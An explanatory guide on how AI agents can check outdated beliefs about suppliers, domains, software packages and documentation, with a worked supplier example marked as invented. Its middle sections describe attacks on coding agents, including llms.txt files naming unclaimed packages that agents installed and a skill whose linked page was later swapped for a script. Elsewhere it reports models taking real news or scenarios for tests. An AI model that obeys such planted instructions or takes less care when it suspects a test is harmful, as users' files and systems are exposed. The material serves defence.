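Agents often miss that someone has died when the request doesn't mention it, so they should search directly for whether the person has died. The search should include the person's full name and something that separates them from namesakes, such as their profession or employer. It should leave out past years, which can exclude the report the agent needs. An obituary in an established newspaper or an announcement by a former employer is good evidence of a death. Finding nothing is weak evidence that a private person is alive, because many deaths never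 appear in the news. A recently published book or article is also weak evidence, since it may be posthumous.

The email account is the hardest part to check from public sources. A reply from Joan Pell's address shows only that someone can use that address. If a domain has lapsed, its new owner can reply as any former employee. If an account is compromised, the domain's registration record and certificate will look normal while an intruder reads the mail.

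The agent should confirm important requests through a second channel, using contact details that did not come from the message itself. Calling the company's main number is better than calling a mobile number in an email signature. Phone numbers can also be reassigned, so the caller should ask for the person and the account by name, then ask whoever answers for a detail that only the supplier would know, such as the last order number.

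The agent can often check less than this. If a colleague confirms that somebody else now handles the account, the agent doesn't need to find out why Pell left or whether she is alive.

### The checks on Velmar

The agent starts with public records, which cost almost nothing, and asks the engineer to make one phone call. The table shows invented results.

| Question | Where the agent looks | Result |
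|---|---|---|
| Has the domain lapsed? | Registration record, through RDAP | Created in 2011, updated in July 2026; owner's name hidden |
| Has anything else about it changed? | Certificate and public logs | Valid certificate; no gap since 2018, but a new issuer since July 2026 |
| Does Velmar still use it? | The customer's own supplier list, which a colleague confirmed by phone in September 2026 | Same domain |
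| Is it the same company? | Company register, using the number on an old invoice | Same number and name, still trading |
| Who owns it? | The register's list of owners and the buyer's announcement | Harrow Tooling, a larger manufacturer, bought it in June 2026 |
| Does it treat files as before? | Current terms for the API | Since August 2026, other Harrow companies may see customers' drawings |
| Does Joan Pell handle the account? | The engineer calls the main number on a 2024 invoice | She left in May 2026; Daniel Okoro took over |

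Harrow's purchase a month earlier is a simpler explanation for the July changes than a sale of the domain to a stranger, since a new parent company often moves a website to its own hosting. The creation date shows that the domain hasn't been deleted and re-registered since 2011, and the supplier list links it to Velmar two months after the changes. Together, these are good evidence that the domain still belongs to Velmar, although the certificate or the creation date alone would not have been.

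The agent should not send the drawings yet. The domain and company are right, but the terms have changed, and the engineer's employer might compete with another part of Harrow. The agent should tell the engineer who bought Velmar and who may now see the files, then wait for a decision. If the engineer agrees, the agent should send the drawings to Okoro at the address Velmar's switchboard gave. It should not send a copy to Pell's old address, because it doesn't know who reads mail there.

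If the record had instead given a creation date of June 2026, the agent should have stopped at once, however familiar the page looked. On the call to Velmar, the engineer would then have had to establish the company's current domain first. In either case, these checks don't show that the client library is safe to install, because the right to publish a package can belong to someone who is no longer connected with the domain.

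## Checking software packages, APIs and tool instructions

The agent's memory of Velmar's client library can be outdated in two ways. Velmar may have renamed or removed a function since March 2025, in which case the remembered call will usually fail with an error. Somebody else may also have gained publishing rights to the package, which could then install and run normally while copying files to a stranger. An agent can often fix an outdated call by trial and error, but it needs to detect a hijacked package before installing it.

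### Calls written for another version

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of the popular Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models had to fill in missing calls in real programs, name functions from descriptions, and recall which inputs a function accepts in a given version. They had no tools and answered without reasoning. The table shows average scores out of 100 for five of the models.

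| Model | Functions that stayed the same | Functions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

The gap was widest for the newest library versions. The three models that the researchers retested with reasoning scored higher, but the gap still widened at the same rate.

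On the missing-call task, describing what the function does raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but adding the version number brought no further gain. Adding a date to a question about an office-holder often helps, but models seem to have learned much less about which call belongs to which version.

An outdated call doesn't always cause an error. Cipollone and colleagues found that when a model picks the wrong function, it often chooses a familiar one that exists in most versions, so the program may still run. When models listed a function's inputs from memory, generally 6 to 14% of them belonged to a different version.

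### What current documentation adds

In 2025, leading models solved only 48 to 51% of the version-specific tasks in *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), as Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *When LLMs Lag Behind*. To measure how much documentation helps, they collected 270 real changes to Python libraries and asked 11 models, all with training cutoffs in 2023, to write a short program using each new or changed function.

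When the models were given only a brief notice of the change, they used the update in 75% of programs, and 43% of those ran. When they were also given the full documentation, they used it in 93%, and 66% of those ran. The share of all programs that used the update and ran therefore rose from about a third to about three fifths. Telling the models to reason first and then check their work against the documentation raised the share of programs using the update that ran to about 74%.

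Some models still relied on what they had learned in training. Even with the documentation and the self-check, 195 of the 2,970 programs did not reflect the update, and about 32 of those used only the old function that the notice listed for replacement. Newer models probably follow documentation better.

The agent also has to open the documentation. *Update from Hell* (2026) records how ten combinations of coding tool and model handled 203 tasks that involved upgrading a library. Each combination consulted documentation, release notes or migration guides in between 18 and 120 of the tasks. GPT-5.5 did so in 18 tasks in GitHub's Copilot CLI and in 97 in OpenAI's Codex, so the software around a model can greatly affect how often it checks these sources.

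The agents looked at the library's installed code more often, in 77 to 180 tasks. This code is a very good source for working out how to write a call, because it is the exact version the program will use. But it can't show whether that version is safe, since the agent has already installed it by then.

Web search can fail too. *GitChameleon 2.0* describes a coding assistant, Zencoder, that could search the internet but still failed a task that depended on the installed version of PyTorch. If that version was too old to include a certain mathematical function, the program had to use SciPy's instead. Many web pages describe the newest version, so an agent should include the version number in its search and check the result against the installed code.

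### Old versions with known flaws

When an API call that an agent remembers fails, the agent can get rid of the error by installing an older release that still supports the call. That release may contain a security flaw that the publisher has since fixed.

Models tend to choose old releases even without such an error. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to state a version for each library they used. The models typically chose versions released 9 to 31 months before their cutoffs. For a model with a January 2026 cutoff, those versions would be 20 to 42 months old by December 2026.

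When the models wrote a version number beside each library, 37 to 56% of the answers included at least one version with a publicly known security flaw. In 72 to 91% of cases, the flaw had become public before the model's cutoff, so newer training data alone would probably not solve the problem. The researchers used only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, so these percentages are higher than they would be for randomly chosen software.

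The old versions also often failed to work. Depending on the model, only 20 to 63% of the programs installed and passed an automatic check of their calls. Telling the models to choose safe versions did not meaningfully help, but giving them version limits from an outside source greatly reduced the number of known flaws. The agent should therefore get the version number from a registry and a vulnerability database, never from memory.

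### The axios hijack

Programs use the JavaScript library axios to send web requests, and about 174,000 other packages depend on it. On 31 March 2026, somebody took over a maintainer's account on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, and published two malicious releases of axios, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4.

Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) reports that the first of the two bad releases appeared at 00:21 UTC and that npm removed both at about 03:40. Axios's own code was the same in 1.14.1 as in the genuine 1.14.0. The only meaningful change was a new dependency (another package installed along with axios), which installed a program for controlling the computer remotely. The dependency did this during installation, before anyone used axios, and then removed the evidence from its own folder, so an agent that inspected that folder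 afterwards would have found nothing wrong.

The registry's publication records did show a difference:

| Record | 1.14.0 (genuine) | 1.14.1 (malicious) |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The project's automated release process on GitHub | The maintainer's personal account |
| Trusted-publisher entry | Present | Missing |
| Maintainer's email address | His usual one | A new one |

Trusted publishing lets a registry accept releases from a particular automated process without a long-lived access token. The axios project had set it up for the 1.x releases, but the maintainer's account could still publish directly. The older 0.x line still relied on a long-lived token, so a missing trusted publishing record might not have looked unusual for 0.30.4. Many legitimate projects have never used trusted publishing, so an agent should compare each release with earlier ones in the same line.

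The attacker also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and used it to delete two public warnings about the hijack, so the project's own page was not an independent source during the attack. A second maintainer could not remove the attacker because the hijacked account had higher permissions, so they had to contact npm directly.

### What each safeguard establishes

A version pin makes the installer use one specific release instead of the newest. Anyone who had pinned axios to 1.14.0 would not have received 1.14.1 that night. The package's dependencies must be pinned too, because installing the package can otherwise bring in a new release of one of them. A pin doesn't show that the chosen release is safe, and it blocks security fixes until somebody changes it.

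A file hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. An installer can detect any change to a file by comparing the download's hash with one recorded earlier, even if the name and version number are the same. But if a team had first recorded the hash from the malicious axios 1.14.1 release, this check would have kept approving that file.

Signed provenance is a digitally signed, hard-to-forge record that links a release to its source code and to the process that built it. It would have helped with 1.14.1, which bypassed the usual process. It would not necessarily stop an attacker who can change the source code and then start that process, as the axios attacker might have been able to do with the GitHub account. The buyer of the WordPress plugins owned them, so he could have produced valid provenance for the backdoor.

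A waiting period makes the installer ignore releases younger than, say, seven days. The malicious axios releases were available for just over three hours, so even a one-day wait would have avoided them. But waiting only helps if somebody examines the release in the meantime. Security firms examine popular packages like axios quickly, but perhaps nobody would examine a new release of Velmar's library. Waiting also delays security fixes.

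A package registry can protect against outdated release lists by signing each list together with an expiry date, after which the installer rejects it. The Update Framework, a design for software repositories, works this way. Without an expiry date, an old copy of the registry, or an attacker who controls the connection to it, could keep offering a correctly signed but outdated list and hide the release that fixes a flaw.

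The next table compares how the five safeguards would work against the axios hijack, the WordPress backdoor and an old release with a known flaw, assuming each safeguard was available.

| Safeguard | axios 1.14.1 | WordPress backdoor | Old release with a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pin | Stops it, if the pin is to an earlier release | Stops it, if the pin is to a release from before the backdoor | Keeps the flaw |
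| File hash | Helps only together with a pin | Helps only together with a pin | No help |
| Signed provenance | Reveals that the usual process was bypassed | No help, since the legal owner published it | No help |
| Seven-day wait | Stops it | No help, since nobody noticed for eight months | Delays the fix |
| Signed freshness date | No help, since the bad release really was the newest | No help | Makes it harder to hide the fix |

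A sensible default is to install the newest release that is past the waiting period, has the same kind of publication record as its predecessors, and has no serious flaw listed in a public vulnerability database. The agent should then pin that release with its hash and repeat this process regularly.

Urgent security fixes need an exception to the waiting period, because attackers may already be exploiting the flaw in the older version. The agent should confirm the flaw in the vulnerability database before it skips the wait. A publisher's note that a release is urgent isn't enough, since a hijacker could write the same note.

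### Official instructions that name unclaimed packages

Reading a company's latest documentation is usually a good way to replace an outdated package name, but even the latest version may be out of date. Some companies publish a file called llms.txt, which gives AI agents a short guide to the website and often includes installation instructions.

The security firm Pandex examined these files on the websites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports that it scanned 6,214 domains and found 8,265 files. On 120 sites, about 2% of those scanned, at least one file referred to a package or domain that nobody had registered.

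The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when installed. The first contact came after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. One came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

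Tom's Hardware gives a slightly different count, 8,565 files with 237 faulty references. Some packages no longer existed or had moved, some did not exist yet, and other names were misspelled. The researchers also found that somebody had already exploited such a name with real malware.

The agents had the right company and website but wrongly assumed that the company controlled every package name on it. To avoid this mistake, an agent should look up each package in its registry and compare the publisher and first release date with the documentation. If a page from 2025 recommends a package first released last week, a stranger may have claimed the name.

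Companies may also fail to notice when somebody else edits these files. *The file nobody watches* (webhosting.today, 2026) examined 736 hosting and infrastructure companies and found that 110 published an llms.txt file. None of the 110 had a control that would detect changes to the file.

It is unclear how often agents read the files. Common Crawl, an organization that archives the web, cites a test by the marketing firm Semrush in which four AI crawlers never visited one site over two months. Crawlers collect pages in bulk, while a coding agent opens a page because it needs instructions for a task, so the installations that Pandex recorded are more relevant to agents. However, those installations can't show how common the problem is.

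### Approved instructions that change later

A skill is a set of instructions that an agent loads and follows almost as if the user had written them. In June 2026, The Hacker News reported an experiment in which the security firm AIR published a skill for building web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. For all setup instructions, the skill directed the agent to a web page that AIR controlled.

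At first, that link led to Google's real documentation. Every security scanner that AIR tried, including those from Cisco and Nvidia, marked the skill as safe. AIR also got the skill accepted into a collection with about 36,000 stars on GitHub, which made the skill look popular. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the linked page with instructions to run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a criminal could have used a script like this to read files.

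AIR estimates that the skill reached 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR had a reason to make the problem look large because it was about to launch a managed marketplace for skills. The weakness itself is well established. Three weeks earlier, another security firm, Trail of Bits, had got past several of the same scanners, and Anthropic's documentation already warned that external content can change after somebody has vetted a skill.

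The scanners had approved the files in the package, but the agent acted on a page outside it. A hash of the skill would have stayed the same, because only the linked page changed. Remote tools have a similar weakness if their operator can rewrite the descriptions that agents read.

The safest remedy is to save a copy of the linked instructions, review it together with the skill, and have the agent follow only that copy. If the live page later differs, someone should review the new text before the agent uses it. The comparison should cover only the instructions, since a new date or advertisement elsewhere on the page would otherwise trigger a review. The saved copy can go out of date like a pinned package, so its owner still has to look for corrections. Limiting what the agent can reach also reduces the damage if a review misses something.

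### Checking Velmar's library and API

The agent has already confirmed Velmar's domain, so it can start with the documentation there. It should take the steps below in order. The results shown are invented.

1. **Find the current package name.** The documentation lists a package called velmar-connect, while the agent remembers velmar-client.
2. **Look up both names in the registry.** The account that has published velmar-client since 2019 also publishes velmar-connect. In September 2026 it marked the old package as replaced by the new one.
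3. **Compare the publication records.** Version 2.4.0, from October, came from Velmar's automated release process, as did every earlier version. Version 2.4.1 appeared yesterday and came directly from a personal account.
4. **Search for known flaws.** A public vulnerability database lists none for 2.4.0 or its dependencies.
5. **Pin the release.** The agent pins 2.4.0 and all its dependencies, with hashes, after checking who publishes any dependency that it doesn't already use.
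6. **Install it in isolation.** The agent uses an environment without drawings or passwords and turns off installation scripts, which this package doesn't need.
7. **Read the installed code and the current API documentation.** Velmar has withdrawn the API address that the agent remembers. The new API accepts the same call but has an extra, optional setting for who may see an uploaded file.
8. **Test the call.** The agent uploads a blank drawing without the extra setting, and the API makes it visible to every company in the Harrow group.

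The second step gives good evidence for the new name because the website and the registry account agree. If an unknown account had first published velmar-connect last week, the agent should have stopped and asked Velmar.

Version 2.4.1 may be harmless, since an employee could have published it by hand because the automated process was broken. But its record differs from those of earlier versions in the same way that axios 1.14.1's did, so the agent should not use it and should ask the engineer to report it through Velmar's switchboard. The drawings should wait until Velmar explains the release, even though 2.4.0 looks sound. The intruder in the axios case controlled two accounts, and someone who took over Velmar's publishing account might also have reached its customers' files.

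The extra setting also affects the engineer's pending decision about Harrow. If the agent had changed only the address in the call it remembered, the upload would have succeeded and shared the drawings with the whole group. According to the documentation, the setting can restrict a file to Velmar's staff. The agent should test this with another blank drawing, check that the restriction holds under the current terms, and then offer the setting to the engineer as an alternative to sharing or withholding the drawings.

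## Weighing new evidence against what the model learned in training

A fresh check sometimes contradicts what the model learned in training. Suppose that, while the drawings are on hold until Velmar explains the odd release, the engineer receives an email from a genuine Velmar address. The email says that Velmar has moved to a new domain because of the Harrow purchase and asks customers to send files there. The agent could dismiss a true notice because it conflicts with its training, or believe a false one and send the drawings to a thief.

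### Rejecting true news

In February 2026, a user of Google's Gemini 3 Pro published parts of the reasoning the model had written before answering. When asked who led the American Department of War, the model found 2026 news items mentioning a second Trump term and treated them as satire or an alternate reality. On another question, it concluded that its search results were almost certainly simulated and that somebody was testing it. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so its answers alone would not have revealed the problem.

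The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* describes a similar case from November 2025. Gemini 3 rejected the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's statement that it was 2025 and accused him of trying to mislead it. It accepted the date after a Google search. In the Google forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the older model suggested that the user's clock was a year ahead.

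Andon Labs, which tests agents in simulated businesses, reported a related case in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini noticed that the user gave the date as 10 August 2026 while the system gave 17 September 2025. It correctly inferred that it was in a simulation and began to question other details, such as how easily suppliers accepted payment.

These are anecdotes that people shared because they were strange, and nobody appears to have counted how often newer models dismiss real news as fiction. An agent that makes this mistake may take less care because it believes nobody can get hurt. It should treat conflicting dates as a possible clock error, check the date, and otherwise act as if the task is real. If the task turns out to be a test, the agent has lost very little by being careful.

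In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) come closest to a systematic test. They collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, such as drug labels, company finances and athletes' clubs. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with its own search tool, then gave Luna and six open-model set-ups identical search results. With the shared results, the models correctly answered 86 to 95% of the simple questions they attempted.

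Many of the errors came from models not reading the pages they found. When models relied on the short extracts in the search results, 6.4% of their answers were outdated, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. In one case, Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. It had searched once, opened no pages, and cited an old article on PayPal's website.

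Putting a page with the current facts in the prompt does not always stop a model from endorsing an outdated claim. Gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes when it had to find the page itself, and none when the page was in its prompt. The smaller qwen3-8b still endorsed 8 of 49 with the page in its prompt. In those failures, the athlete's new club ranked above the old one in the model's earlier layers, but the old club ranked higher in the final layers.

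An operator can reduce these errors by making the agent open the page and by repeating the question after each page. In a task where models had to find one outdated line among true ones, repeating the prompt fixed 26% of the failures.

### Accepting a false update

Earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether models rely on what they learned in training or on the text they are given. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes some of the disagreement to the quality of the text. In a 2021 study that swapped one name for another in a passage, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024), which used fluent passages written to support the false answer, models followed the text 96% of the time. Models are therefore much more likely to accept a false passage when it is well written.

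*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six then-current models on 1,294 questions, each with a document in which the researchers had altered the answer. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, Claude Opus followed the document 31% of the time and GPT-3.5 63%. Models were less likely to follow the document when they were confident in their own answer or when the false answer was far from the truth. For example, GPT-4o's own answer for a drug's maximum daily dose was 20 milligrams. It accepted a document that gave 45 but rejected one that gave 300. Rejecting implausible answers is little help against a false notice of a new address, because a fraudster will choose a believable one.

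Text can also be true but describe the wrong time. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked five models about the present while showing them an outdated paragraph, and scores fell by 18% on average. When they asked about a past date and showed a newer paragraph, scores fell by 48%. An agent faces the same problem when it has a newer text but needs to know which terms applied when a contract was signed. When the researchers removed the dates from the newer paragraphs, GPT-4o wrongly repeated the paragraph's answer on 40% of questions, up from 15%.

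Making a model more willing to believe new text doesn't solve the problem of outdated beliefs, because the model also becomes more willing to believe false text. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models with reports that contradicted facts they knew. Three differently worded reports raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of legitimate updates from 6% to 41%, and its acceptance of lies from 6% to 31%.

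A false notice can also name a trusted source that did not send it. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), naming a source gives a message more weight even when nothing proves that the source sent it. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) reports that most of 27 models relied more on documents than on users, and could not distinguish helpful outside information from harmful information. An agent that favors documents might believe the email over an engineer who has just spoken to Velmar.

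Models sometimes act on a statement while keeping track of where it came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, put false facts in the prompt of a small model, Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model went along with them in 30% of its answers but usually named the prompt as the source. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also appeared more often in a readout of its internal computation. Further training on such facts largely removed both effects, though the model still tended to attribute events after its training cutoff to the prompt. Naming the source is useful for an agent because an engineer who reads "According to an email of 4 December, Velmar has moved", rather than just "Velmar has moved", can see what the claim rests on.

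### Telling a model to set its memory aside

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give good reason to doubt that an operator can avoid the conflict by telling the agent to forget what it knows about Velmar and judge only from current documents. They gave nine models forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some questions were about events that happened before every model's cutoff, so the models could have learned the outcomes in training. The rest were about events after every cutoff.

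The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in forecast accuracy between the two groups. Human forecasters found the groups about equally hard, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the rest. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the influence of knowing about later events. The three models trained to reason at length had a larger gap than the other six, even though almost 99% of their reasoning contained no reference to later events.

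The study measured the influence of knowledge that improved the answers, and an outdated belief may have a weaker or stronger influence. Still, it seems safer to limit what the model has to judge. The agent can copy the address and date from each document into separate fields, and ordinary software can compare them. The model's memory could still cause a copying error, but it would not determine which address is treated as current.

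### How much a notice of a move proves

An honest supplier and a fraudster would send much the same email about a new domain, so its wording and logo prove almost nothing. It is still evidence, because some notices are more likely to arrive than others. Bayes' rule gives the effect:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that Velmar has moved to a new domain since a colleague last confirmed the old one in September. If it has moved, there is an 80% chance that it would have emailed this customer a notice. If it has not, there is a 1% chance that a fraudster would have emailed one. The odds of a move start at 5 to 95, or about 0.053. The email is 80 times as likely if Velmar has moved as if it has not, so the odds rise to about 4.2, a probability of 81%.

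For a low-risk task, 81% might be enough. But if sending the drawings to a thief would cost $50,000, the remaining 19% means an expected loss of about $9,600, so the engineer should call Velmar on the number from an old invoice. Suppose Velmar's staff would confirm a real move 95% of the time and would wrongly confirm a false one 1% of the time, perhaps because they had read the same email. A confirmation then multiplies the odds by another 95.

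| Evidence | Chance that Velmar has moved | Expected loss from using the new address |
|---|---|---|
| The email | 81% | $9,600 |
| The email and a reminder from the same account | 81% | $9,600 |
| The email and a confirmation by phone | 99.8% | $125 |
| The email, but no confirmation by phone | 18% | $41,000 |

The reminder adds nothing because a fraudster is as likely to send one as Velmar is. If the agent treated it as new evidence and multiplied the odds by 80 again, it would get 99.7%, almost as high as after the phone call. The last row still gives an 18% chance of a real move because the person who answers may not have heard about it, so the engineer should ask for somebody who would know.

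The news that Harrow has bought Velmar makes a move more likely, but it also makes a fraudulent notice more likely, because fraudsters read the same news. If it raises the chance of a move to 20% and the chance of a fraudulent notice to 5%, the probability of a move given the email is 80%, almost the same as before. A notice can therefore match the news perfectly without being more credible as a result.

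All these numbers are invented, and they leave out one possibility. Velmar may really have moved while a fraudster sends customers a different address. So the engineer should ask Velmar to read out its new address, not just confirm that it has moved.

### Copies that look like confirmations

The reminder is an obvious copy, but copies on the web are harder to recognize. Metales and colleagues found that about 19% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared owners or licensed content.

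They also tested whether models count such copies as confirmations, using false claims about invented people so that the models could not rely on what they learned in training. A small model, phi4, accepted 21% of the claims after reading one report and 90% after reading three identical reports from different outlets. A note saying that all three came from one wire story barely lowered phi4's acceptance rate, but it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76% to zero. Labeling each report with its original source therefore seems worthwhile with a capable model.

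In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster and colleagues (2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the information from the weaker source could reverse this preference.

Software can remove some copies before they reach the model. The detector that Metales and colleagues used caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. For important claims, the agent has to trace each report to its origin. *LaunderBench* (2026) notes that expert fact-checkers do this.

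Reports with a shared source can still add information if their errors are partly independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a formula for measurements with normally distributed errors of the same size. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, *k* reports are worth *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. Three exact copies (*ρ* = 1) count as one report, and three reports with *ρ* = 0.5 count as 1.5.

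An instruction to count every source once can therefore make an agent ignore useful evidence. Shao and colleagues gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in a puzzle where each source had issued three reports with independent errors. Both models followed it almost perfectly, and their typical error rose from nearly zero to about 21 percentage points. Telling an agent to ignore copies is better than telling it to ignore every further report from the same organization. For example, a call to Velmar's switchboard can help check an email from Velmar, because an intruder in the email system usually can't answer the phone.

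### Beliefs that expired and beliefs that were never true

Once the agent accepts new information, it has to decide what to do with the old belief. Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguished two cases in their 1991 paper *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*. In revision, the world has stayed the same and the old belief was wrong. In an update, the old belief may have been right, but the world has changed.

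The same statement can lead to different conclusions depending on whether the world has changed. Suppose the agent knows that Velmar keeps a customer's old drawings on either server A or server B, but not on both. It then learns that they are on server A. If nothing has changed, the drawings are not on server B. But if Velmar has just put a copy on server A, the agent has to consider both possible starting points. The drawings are still only on A if they were there already, but they are now on both servers if they started on B. Server B may therefore still hold confidential files. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) describes considering each starting point separately as the core of Katsuno and Mendelzon's method, which changes each possible state of the world only as much as the new information requires.

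The distinction also affects how the agent treats past decisions. If it learns that Daniel Okoro took over the account in May 2026, it should update its belief about Joan Pell, but a discount she approved in 2025 still stands. If Velmar says Pell never handled the account, the agent should revise the belief and also ask whether the discount was valid.

Many of these conflicts disappear if every belief has a date. "Pell handled the account in October 2024" and "Okoro handles it in December 2026" can both be true. *Reasoning About Action and Change* credits Friedman and Halpern with showing that revision works even in a changing world if statements are dated, because a dated statement does not stop being true. They also warned in *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) that Katsuno and Mendelzon's method of updating depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use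 in AI.

Some news requires both an update and a revision. If Pell had left in June 2024, the agent would have to record her successor and also correct its belief that she still held the post in October 2024, which came from a trade-fair notice that must have been wrong.

### When a source stops being reliable

A source can be safe until a certain date and unsafe afterwards, as axios was until 31 March 2026. The agent has to work out that date, which is often well before anybody noticed a problem. In the WordPress case, a cautious user would doubt every release since the sale, not just those that came out after people discovered the backdoor.

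| What happened | When to start doubting the source | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder took over an account | When somebody last confirmed that only the owner had access | Earlier statements, if the intruder could not have altered them |
| A stranger acquired a domain | When the former owner lost control | Earlier statements, as evidence about the former owner only |
| The owner changed its terms | When the new terms took effect | The old terms, for the period they covered |
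| The source was fraudulent from the start | From its first statement | Nothing, unless another source confirms it |

Suppose Velmar now discovers that an intruder has been using an employee's accounts. The first known misuse was release 2.4.1 on 2 December, but staff last confirmed on 20 November that only the employee had access. The agent should doubt everything those accounts have published or sent since 20 November, including the release and the email about the new domain. Version 2.4.0 dates from October, so the agent can still trust it if its hash matches one recorded before 20 November. The agent can also still trust Okoro's name, which the engineer learned by phone.

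A page's old date does not prove its contents are old, because the intruder may have edited the page. The agent should compare the page with a copy from before 20 November, such as an archived version or an attachment in the customer's own files. A suspect statement may still be true, but it needs confirmation from a source the intruder could not reach.

### A procedure for conflicts

An agent can handle most conflicts between memory and new evidence in four steps:

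1. Compare the dates. The agent should find out what period each statement describes, which may differ from when somebody published it. If the new statement describes a later time, both may be true.
2. Check whether the sources are independent. The agent should trace each report to its origin, count copies once, and look for an independent source that the sender can't alter either.
3. Judge how plausible the change is. The agent should use the change rate for that kind of fact and the age of its own knowledge. It should not reject a report merely because it is surprising.
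4. Consider the stakes. The more harm a mistake could do, and the harder it would be to undo, the more certain the agent has to be before acting.

Gemini 3 Pro in effect started with plausibility. It compared the news with what it had learned in training, so real events looked like satire. Checking dates first would have shown that the news described a period its training didn't cover. An agent should consider the stakes last because they affect how much evidence it needs, not what is true.

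The table applies the procedure to the email and to a report that John Ternus is chief executive of Apple. The report contradicts what a model with a January 2026 cutoff learned in training.

| Step | Ternus runs Apple | Velmar has a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | He took over in September 2026, after the cutoff, so the memory can have been right | The email is newer than the September confirmation, so both can be right |
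| Independence | The agent can compare Apple's website with a news outlet's own reporting | The email is the only source, and a reminder would not be a second one |
| Plausibility | About 11% of large companies change chief executive in a year | Companies do move after a takeover, and fraudsters know this |
| Stakes | Low for a quiz question | High, because nobody can recall the drawings |
| Decision | Accept the report and answer | Keep the old address on record, send nothing, and ask the engineer to call Velmar |

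If the phone call doesn't settle which address is correct, the agent should keep both on record with their dates and sources instead of picking the one that seems more likely. It should mark the new address as unconfirmed and leave the drawings where they are until an authorized person at Velmar confirms one of the addresses.

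## Recording when a fact was checked and when to check again

Suppose the engineer calls Velmar on 4 December 2026, and its head of IT says that the company has kept its old domain and that the email was a fraud. The agent will probably save this result to avoid repeating the checks for the next order. But Velmar could sell the domain in January or let it lapse in March. If the agent saves only "supplier verified", it has replaced an outdated belief from training with a note that will go out of date in the same way. The note may be harder to doubt because it came from a real check.

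In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents act on such notes. In their simulated histories, an agent checks items such as software packages before publishing them, and saves the results, which are true at the time. Much later, a user mentions in passing that a signing key is no longer valid. Every package that depends on the key now fails, but the user names only the key. An agent that stored each fact separately published 62% of the items that had failed because of something they depended on.

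### What the record should contain

A useful record contains a claim narrow enough to check again and lists the conditions under which the agent should stop relying on it. The example below is for Velmar's domain and uses invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The company with the number on our 2024 invoice controls the domain it has used since 2011 |
| Sources | Registration record; Velmar's head of IT, reached through the main number on that invoice |
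| Date checked | 4 December 2026 |
| Not established | Whether the intruder copied customers' files; whether library version 2.4.1 is safe; who reads Joan Pell's old mailbox |
| Depends on | The phone number still reaching Velmar; the head of IT knowing about any move |
| Check again | Registration record before every confidential upload; everything by 15 March 2027, when the registration is due to end |
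| Cancel early if | The creation date or registrant changes, someone buys Velmar or Harrow, or Velmar reports another intrusion |

An expiry date is useful even when an agent knows a fact's source, because the fact can still become outdated. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a genuine booking confirmation, which an agent can still trace to the hotel after somebody has cancelled the booking.

The agent should also record both when a fact was true and when it learned the fact. Pell left in May 2026, but the agent found out months later. *LEDGER* (2026) explains that some databases keep both dates and give an old entry an end date instead of overwriting it, so the agent could still work out who handled the account in 2025. LEDGER's own, simpler memory system treats a fact as starting when somebody states it, so it would date Pell's departure to the day the agent heard about it.

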